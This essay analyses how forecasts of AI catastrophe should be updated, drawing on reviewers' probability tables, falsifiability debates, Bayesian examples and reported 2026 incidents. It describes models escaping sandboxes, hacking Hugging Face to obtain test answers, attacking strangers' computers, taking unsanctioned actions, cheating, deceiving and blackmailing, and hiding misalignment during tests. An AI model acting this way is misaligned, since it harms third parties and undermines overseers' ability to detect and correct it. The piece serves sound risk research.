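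Some tests have been more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and confirmed no attempts to sabotage safety research. These were older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and finding no sabotage is weaker evidence than finding it would have been.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe, general misalignment that nobody had noticed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

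If current systems are safe only because they are too weak to do serious harm, their safety is almost no evidence about premise 3, which assumes that systems have become capable enough to count as APS. Confidence in the safety of those more capable systems would need a different basis.

This evidence makes a figure as low as Thorstad's 0.1% very hard to defend. An experienced developer that was trying to make a safe model released one that attacked strangers' computers, and learned of the attacks afterwards. The evidence doesn't show whether 15% or 75% is closer to the truth. The failures of 2026 happened in hacking exercises with safeguards switched off, and nobody knows whether training will keep pace with more capable systems.

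### Whether warning shots have brought correction

No AI failure has caused close to a trillion dollars of damage. The smaller accidents of 2026 did closely resemble the warning shot that Carlsmith imagined in 2022, in which an AI escapes from a laboratory and steals cryptocurrency. Mythos 5 searched for cryptocurrency. An OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox, a sealed test environment, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*.

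Carlsmith had been confident that people would at least notice a warning shot, but in 2026 even noticing was slow. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI took more than a week to discover what its model was doing, despite repeated warnings that something like this was coming. Anthropic missed an incident from January until August. It had first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and after finding the January case it widened the search to 481 million and found nothing else as bad. AISI's staff responded faster, starting to review the agent's activity within minutes of a security alert and shutting down every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier.

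AISI has since stopped allowing internet access by default in its hacking tests, and is adding monitors that can block an agent while it works. Anthropic added tests modelled on the incidents and stricter rules for outside partners that use its models without safeguards. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation, but it later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased.

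Most of these measures make it harder for a misbehaving model to reach anything important. That is useful, but easier than producing a model that doesn't misbehave, and it will work less well against more capable systems. AISI noted that in several cases only an alert human had prevented a worse outcome.

Governments have moved more slowly. On September 30, 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the OpenAI case and patterns across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Politicians have evidently noticed the incidents, but the hearing does not commit anyone to act on them.

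The evidence on premise 4 is mixed so far. Warnings arrived while the damage was still small, and developers responded to them, as optimists had hoped. But the harm was also cheap to fix, and no company has yet had to give up a very profitable product because of it. The record gives no strong reason to move far from Carlsmith's 65% in either direction.

### Disempowerment and what it would cost

Nobody has tested premise 5, because humanity hasn't come close to losing control permanently, so the evidence is indirect. Carlsmith thought the world was more likely to recover from serious failures if AI improved gradually, so METR's finding that progress has sped up is mildly bad news. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but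 that is a poor basis for changing an estimate by much.

Agents shared accounts in AISI's tests, which is also slight evidence against the hope that rival AI systems would keep one another in check. But those agents were attempting the same exercise, so they had no reason to compete.

Premise 6 is even further from anything researchers can measure. Whether a world run by AI would be a catastrophe depends on what happens in it and on what has value, and studying more capable models can't settle the question of value. Someone who thinks the lives of conscious machines could matter as much as human lives may give a lower probability than someone who doesn't, even if both expect exactly the same future.

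### What the reviewers' old figures now imply

The evidence has therefore come close to settling only the first two premises. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers had serious doubts about these two, so by their own figures they should now be considerably more worried. The table shows what each reviewer's total would be if both premises were certain and their other answers stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Premises 1 and 2 together | Total in the review | Total if both are certain |
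|---|---:|---:|---:|
| David Wallace | 8% | 2% | 21% |
| David Thorstad | 15% | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 20% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 24% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Neel Nanda | 33% | 9% | 28% |
| Christian Tarsney | 44% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 45% | 2% | 5% |
| Ben Levinstein | 49% | 12% | 23% |
| Eli Lifland | 59% | 30% | 51% |

Wallace gave no figure for premise 6, so it counts as certain in his new total. Giving premises 1 and 2 a 95% probability each would lower every number in the last column by about a tenth of its value, to 46% for Lifland and 19% for Wallace. Carlsmith's 2021 figures give 9.9% if both premises are certain.

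If the first two premises were certain, the median across all twelve reviewers would rise from just under 3% to about 15%. That median is fragile because it falls in the wide gap between Tarsney's 8% and Wallace's 21%. The superforecasters' stated total would rise much less, from 1% to 1.4%, because by May 2023 they had already given the two premises a joint probability of 72%.

The reviewers would still disagree widely. Lifland's total was about 75 times Garfinkel's and would now be about 30 times as high. The remaining disagreement comes entirely from premises 3 to 6, where there is much less evidence.

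This calculation assumes that the later premises don't depend on when the systems arrive, but they probably do. The reviewers were asked to imagine that APS systems became feasible before 2070. A reviewer like Aschenbrenner, who thought this only 25% likely, may well have pictured the 2050s or 2060s. For Carlsmith, arrival in the late 2020s would remove most of the time he had allowed for preparation. Raising his probabilities for premise 3 to 55% and premise 5 to 50% for this reason would increase the 9.9% to 17%.

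Early arrival could also lower the later figures. Researchers can now study misbehaviour in real models, which they couldn't do in 2021, and those models follow instructions better than many people expected. A reviewer who thinks these advantages outweigh the lost decades could reasonably give a lower figure than the one in the table.

Wallace suspected that developers would have to understand an AI's goals to build an APS system, which would make alignment easier by the time anyone succeeded. But Anthropic built Mythos 5 without being able to say exactly why it reasoned as it did. If APS systems come from the same methods, one of his reasons for giving premise 3 only 30% no longer holds.

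## Whether the estimates respond to evidence or absorb it

Nobody can learn anything about the world from an estimate that every observation either raises or leaves unchanged. Someone who expects a catastrophe can reason in a way that produces such an estimate. If a new AI model behaves well in testing, they can reply that a really dangerous model would behave well while people were watching. If it misbehaves, they can say this shows how hard alignment is. They can take a much more capable successor as a sign that the danger is closer than people thought. If nobody responds to a warning shot, they can call society incompetent, and if somebody does respond, they can say the response treated only the symptom.

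The events of 2026 gave people many chances to discount good news. When Claude Opus 5.5 behaved well in the AISI experiment, for example, the researchers suspected that it had partly noticed it was being tested. They had some evidence for this and may well be right. But a forecaster who always finds such a reason to discount good news has stopped responding to evidence.

### The charge in print

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the fullest published version of this charge. Matthew Barnett had argued in 2023 that GPT-4's grasp of human values should have made people less worried. He and his co-authors founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they open the essay by saying that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They therefore have a commercial interest in the answer, which is a reason to check their argument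 carefully but doesn't refute it.

Barnett and colleagues are criticizing the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, not a stage-by-stage estimate. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory of training that predicts something about existing models. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations its training never covered, and they rarely catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendliness is poor evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say much the same about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence of a plot.

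The cookie analogy is a good reminder that a motive can be possible without being probable, but it is less useful for estimating how probable the motive is. People trust a colleague's baking because they have met many colleagues and almost no poisoners, and nobody has comparable experience with systems more capable than humans.

Barnett and colleagues also have trouble meeting their own standard. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by real models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, as signs that training produces alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all of these things, so the list fits "human drives" better. But then good behaviour and any bad behaviour found in humans both support their view. To make it testable, they would have to say what an alien drive would look like. S.K.'s point-by-point reply, in *Mechanize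 Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, suggests one candidate, an obsession with spirals that GPT-4o and some Claude models shared. S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort anyway, since ordinary ones didn't stop Germans from supporting the Nazis.

A commenter on a forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay made the same complaint about sceptics. The commenter argued that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so the case for them has to rest partly on logic, and that when researchers do produce the dangerous behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as a toy example. Sceptics who reject arguments for lacking experiments, and then reject the experiments as artificial, can't learn anything either.

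The investor Marc Andreessen has made the charge more bluntly, arguing that the fear of AI destroying humanity is not a legitimate scientific concern. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists his premises, including that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. It marks the crucial premise, that arguments for AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable, as implicit because Andreessen relied on it without stating it. That premise may be true of only some of the arguments.

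### What a forecast of 5 percent rules out

The demand that a theory be falsifiable comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (2024) recounts that he attacked induction, the practice of inferring general laws from repeated observations, and proposed falsification in its place. He held that a scientific theory must rule something out. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so a single black swan refutes it.

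Neither outcome would refute an estimated 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, because the estimate treats catastrophe as unlikely but possible. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such figures with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before they were six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but there are no records of many civilisations that built powerful AI from which to calculate a rate of catastrophe.

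Most forecasts of single events lack such records, yet people can still tell good forecasters from bad ones. Someone who gives a hundred unrelated events a 5% chance each is a bad forecaster if thirty of them happen. For a forecast about 2070, it is more practical to look at what the forecaster expected to happen before then.

An argument split into stages gives critics much more to check than a book that predicts only the ending, whatever the split does to the total estimate. Carlsmith's second premise, for example, would look much weaker today if companies had given up on agents and sold only narrow, specialised tools. He also expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar failure.

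Yudkowsky has replied to such complaints that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, physicists can't say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but they can be practically certain that it will decay within the hour. Similarly, a chess player who can't guess a top program's next move can still be sure of losing to it. But people have watched both processes finish many times. An astronomer who predicts an asteroid strike has no such experience, yet can at least say where in the sky to look for the asteroid next month.

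Another defence is that optimists are often in the same position. An optimist and a pessimist may both expect capable agents and some misbehaviour, and disagree only about whether the final outcome is good or catastrophic. Evidence from the years before that outcome cannot refute either view. This defence is fair, but it gives neither of them a reason to be very confident.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) places the work of the philosopher Imre Lakatos after that of Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Lakatos was more forgiving about failed predictions. He let scientists keep a theory after a bad result by adjusting it, but he wanted the adjusted theory to make new predictions and at least some of them to come true. If the adjustments only explain away the latest bad result, the theory is degenerating.

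Applying Lakatos's demand to the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky over GPT-4's grasp of human values makes it less important which of them remembers the old arguments correctly. If the hard part is making AI care about human values, as Yudkowsky says, some models should correctly judge an action to be wrong when asked and take it anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues found Mythos 5 doing this in 2026. The finding supports Yudkowsky's version only modestly, because he hadn't predicted how often this would happen and some newer models behaved much better.

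Forecasters who revise a probability should also revise what they expect to observe. Someone who goes from 5% to 10% because they now think governments will ignore warnings should expect to see governments ignore some warnings in the next few years. If their expectations stay exactly the same, it is hard to say what they have changed their mind about.

### What a passed test should do

Suppose a forecaster thinks a new system has a 40% chance of being misaligned. Suppose also that a misaligned system would pass a certain safety test 80% of the time, perhaps because it hid its aims or the test gave it no reason to misbehave, and that an aligned one would pass 95% of the time. The table shows what to expect from a hundred such systems.

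| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misaligned | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Aligned | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| All systems | 89 | 11 | 100 |

Of the 89 systems that pass, 32 (36%) are misaligned, and of the 11 that fail, 8 (73%) are. So a pass should lower the forecaster's figure from 40% to 36%, and a failure should raise it to 73%. The rise is about eight times as large as the fall, but a pass is about eight times as likely as a failure, so the average stays at 40%, as the expected-evidence rule requires.

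A worried forecaster can therefore react far more strongly to bad behaviour than to good behaviour without being biased, but should still lower a 40% estimate after the system passes a test. The first pass lowers it by only four points, but passing ten independent tests would bring it down to 11%. Ten similar tests would lower it much less, because a system that can fool one of them can probably fool the others.

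In his 2023 essay on changing one's mind about AI risk, Carlsmith describes a conversation he overheard in 2018 about systems that develop aims of their own during training. Someone who was worried about AI was willing to accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort", so only arguments that don't rest on observation could reassure them. Carlsmith grants that the remark was offhand but objects that evidence doesn't work like that. Anyone who followed this policy would know that observations could only make them more worried, and so should already have raised their estimate.

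The usual defence is that misaligned systems would recognise a test. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives empirical and theoretical support for assuming that such systems would hide their misalignment until they were confident of overpowering humans. The empirical support is that current models have situational awareness, meaning they can often tell what kind of situation they are in. The theoretical argument is that an intelligent system wouldn't reveal its aims if that would put it at a disadvantage.

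In the example, a forecaster who accepts this should raise the 80%. If misaligned systems pass 95% of the time, just as aligned ones do, the figure stays at 40% whether a system passes or fails, so a failure is no more cause for alarm than a pass.

A forecaster can consistently find passes uninformative and failures alarming if they believe failures are very rare. Suppose they put the probability that a system is misaligned at 40%, and expect misaligned systems to pass 99% of the time and aligned ones 99.99%. Then a pass lowers the probability only to 39.8%, but a failure raises it to 98.5%. These assumptions imply only about one failure in 250 tests. If failures are much more common than that, either misaligned systems are worse at hiding than the forecaster thought, which makes a pass stronger evidence of alignment, or aligned systems fail more often, which makes a failure weaker evidence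 of misalignment.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 hacking runs, or about one in twelve. Those runs weren't a safety test of this kind, and the safeguards were off, so the rate doesn't apply directly here. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that misaligned models hardly ever reveal their misalignment.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk* (2023), Carlsmith came close to the mistake he criticised. The host asked whether people should take comfort if developers kept releasing more capable models without any disasters. Carlsmith said he didn't, because nobody had claimed that these models would destroy the world. He then cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users earlier that year, as a disturbing sign. He didn't think Bing was pursuing a goal, and called its behaviour more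 like play-acting, but he thought it showed that training by default produces a strange mind that nobody understands.

These two reactions can be consistent. Almost everyone expected the models of 2023 not to cause a disaster, so the lack of one is very weak evidence. Fewer people expected a large company to release a chatbot that threatened its users, so Bing's threats were stronger evidence. But if those threats raised Carlsmith's estimate, a polite and predictable Bing should have lowered it. The same goes for anyone who became more worried after seeing ChatGPT. They can't also hold that a theory of catastrophe makes no predictions about current models, because then ChatGPT would have given them no reason to worry more.

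### How long worry can keep growing

Katja Grace's boat example shows that an estimate can rise year after year without bad reasoning. The people on the river can calculate in advance that their estimated chance of dying will rise from 8% to 10% if they see no sign, by dividing the 8% by the 80% chance of a waterfall.

The same division gives a ceiling for any conjunctive estimate, such as 9.9% for Carlsmith's 2021 figures. Progress in building and selling capable agents can raise an estimate as far as its ceiling, and the forecaster may have expected that. A forecaster whose estimate rises above the ceiling has changed their mind about alignment, damage or control, and should be able to explain why.

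Grace also gives an example in which the worry later subsides. Someone plans a long drive at three o'clock, with a 10% chance that the trip will fall through. As three o'clock approaches and the trip is still on, their chance of having an accident that day gradually rises. Once they are on the road, it falls again because they have fewer miles left to drive.

An estimate of AI catastrophe should eventually fall in the same way if no catastrophe happens. Suppose APS systems arrive in 2030, and a forecaster then sees a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2070, spread evenly over the forty years. After twenty safe years, half of the risky period has passed, and the estimate for the rest should be about 5.3%. If it is still 10%, the forecaster needs to point to something that has gone worse than they expected.

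However, the danger may well be spread unevenly. Critics point out that people worried about earlier, smaller AI models that turned out to be harmless. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares this to a patient trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 and 500. The patient then calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. A model's safety at one level of ability is only limited evidence of safety at the next.

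Years without a catastrophe are some evidence against a warning, and they are stronger evidence if the warning gave a high risk for those years. Suppose someone thinks two advisers are equally likely to be right, one who says that each new step carries a 2% risk of disaster and one who says there is no risk. After three safe steps, the cautious adviser's chance of being right falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If that adviser had said 90% each time, it would fall to about 0.1%. However, a 77% chance of catastrophe by 2070 might put nearly all the danger after 2030, in which case a safe 2026 is hardly evidence against it. Forecasters who want credit for being testable should say how their risk is spread over time.

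Worry can keep growing for a long time only if the danger stays hidden. Carlsmith told the Future of Life Institute that he would be surprised if the danger from AI did. He could imagine everything looking fine until the last moment, but in most of the futures in which AI kills everyone, he expected clear signs beforehand, such as models doing bad things and people failing to understand or regulate them. He also said that hopes for a good outcome imply predictions. If researchers were going to make progress on alignment, or developers were going to slow down, people should see this happening, and worry more if they persistently didn't. By the same logic, they should worry less if they do see it.

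### Three questions for each revision

A forecaster who responds to evidence should be able to say in advance what would lower their estimate. Over several years and several stages, at least one probability should have moved in a reassuring direction, since the evidence is rarely all bad. Changes should be proportional to how surprising the evidence was.

| Revision | Did the author say in advance what would lower it? | Did any stage become less worrying? | Was the change in proportion? |
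|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021–22: 5% to above 10% | By implication | None reported | Can't tell: he named no evidence |
| Shah, 2021: 3% to about 4% | No | No | No new evidence, but a small change |
| Carlsmith, 2023, after the superforecasters' forecasts: slightly down | By implication | The total fell, but he gave no stages | Probably |
| Good Judgment panel, 2022–23: 0.3% to 1% | Not as a group | Yes, three | Can't tell: the membership changed |
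| Robins, June 2025: 2.76% to 3.38% | No clear statement | No | Large for a single paper |
| Robins, 2025–26: 3.38% to 17.42% | No clear statement | Yes, one | Roughly for the stages, not for the total |

None of these revisions gets a clear yes to all three questions. The first row is a close call on the first question. In 2021 Carlsmith described what would raise his estimate, which implies that it should fall if his reasons for doubt held up, but he didn't spell this out. His 2023 essay was much more explicit about what might comfort a sceptic: another slump in AI progress, advances in understanding how models work inside, gradual and well-coordinated development, and no signs of deception or cheating.

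Carlsmith's list is a useful test because anyone can check it. By 2026, progress had sped up and several models had both cheated and deceived people, so on those points the evidence pointed to higher risk. But Carlsmith wrote the list after he had raised his estimate, so it can't show that he raised it in response to evidence.

No evidence prompts a consistency correction, so it makes little sense to judge its size against the evidence, but we can check whether such corrections all go the same way. Carlsmith and Shah both corrected their estimates upward, and Garfinkel thought his 0.4% looked too low, though he never replaced it. If each correction were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all three going up would be one in eight, so this is weak evidence of a pattern. Such a pattern could arise because splitting an argument into stages lowers the answer, or because people recheck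 a low number more readily when those around them are getting worried.

Carlsmith's smaller revision, after he saw the superforecasters' figures, comes closest to following the rule, since he made a small change in response to a small surprise. But he gave no new number, so readers can't check the size of the change.

The panel's medians rose for some premises and fell for others. One would hope to see this from people weighing the evidence stage by stage, but it may also have happened because different people answered.

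Robins gives enough detail to check whether his changes are proportionate to the evidence. He cut his estimate of the chance of alignment without special effort from 40% to 15%. For a single Anthropic paper to justify that cut, its findings had to be almost four times as likely if alignment needs special effort as if it doesn't. That is a large ratio for one set of experiments. Leaving the estimate unchanged after the break-ins of 2026 would make sense only if he had fully expected them.

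His change on warning shots is easier to defend. He raised the chance that humans would catch and stop a misaligned AI from 20% to 30%, which is reasonable if the response to the incidents was about 1.7 times as likely in a world where humans will succeed as in one where they will fail. This is the clearest example of a forecaster counting bad behaviour by AI partly as good news, because he looked at how people reacted to it. Most of the rise in his final estimate came from a change of method that he explained openly, so the rise isn't a sign that he distorts evidence.

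In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and concerned experts, the concerned group lowered its estimates. These weren't stage-by-stage estimates, but the fall is some evidence that people who fear AI can be reassured.

### Very low estimates that stayed low

A sceptic can also absorb evidence without changing their estimate. They can take a model's good behaviour as a sign that alignment is easy, and dismiss an attack on someone by saying that the test was artificial or that engineers will fix the problem. One can test for this by asking a sceptic the same questions in reverse, starting with what would raise their estimate.

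The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study said more clearly than almost anyone else what evidence should affect their estimates. They agreed in advance that a report of dangerous abilities from METR or a similar group would matter. Their median estimate barely moved during the study, but they had no such report to react to. If one appears and their estimates still don't move, it will be fair to accuse them of ignoring evidence.

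Garfinkel also said that models that do dramatically better with more time to think would be relevant evidence. Such models now exist. He could fairly call the evidence ambiguous, but his own reasons suggest that his total should be somewhat higher than 0.4%. He has not published a new estimate.

Thorstad is the hardest case to judge. His figure did fall at one point. By May 2023, according to Carlsmith, he thought that even 0.00002% was too generous, and he doubted that it made sense to estimate the risk at all. He has since said clearly that he would need a strong argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He also writes that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to the degree of failure the argument requires. That suggests a much worse case would influence his view, but he doesn't say how bad it would have to be or how much it would change it.

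He does invite readers to try one of his questions on a model of their choice. Offering such a test is a good habit, but this one is too easy. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests it was supposed to open, it explained why that would be a mistake. A harder test is whether a model acts on such answers during a long task. Mythos 5 did badly at this, and the newer Opus 5.5 did well.

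The lack of visible change in an estimate this low proves very little. Thorstad gives 0.1% to the premise that alignment is much harder than building unsafe systems that people want to use. If the incidents of 2026 were five times as likely when that premise is true as when it is false, his 0.1% should rise to about 0.5%, and his total should rise from 0.00002% to about 0.0001%. He could follow the expected-evidence rule perfectly and still appear to others to have ignored the news. To raise the premise to 10%, the evidence would have to be about 111 times as likely when the premise is true as when it is false.

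To be consistent, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% must believe there is at most a 1% chance that evidence will ever raise their estimate to 10%. If they read about the 2026 incidents and 10% now seems about right, then something very unlikely has happened, their original estimate was unsound, or they didn't update consistently. Carlsmith advises taking the new figure seriously rather than lowering it to protect the old one, which may have been far too low. He gives the same advice to people who were nearly certain of doom and later see signs of hope.
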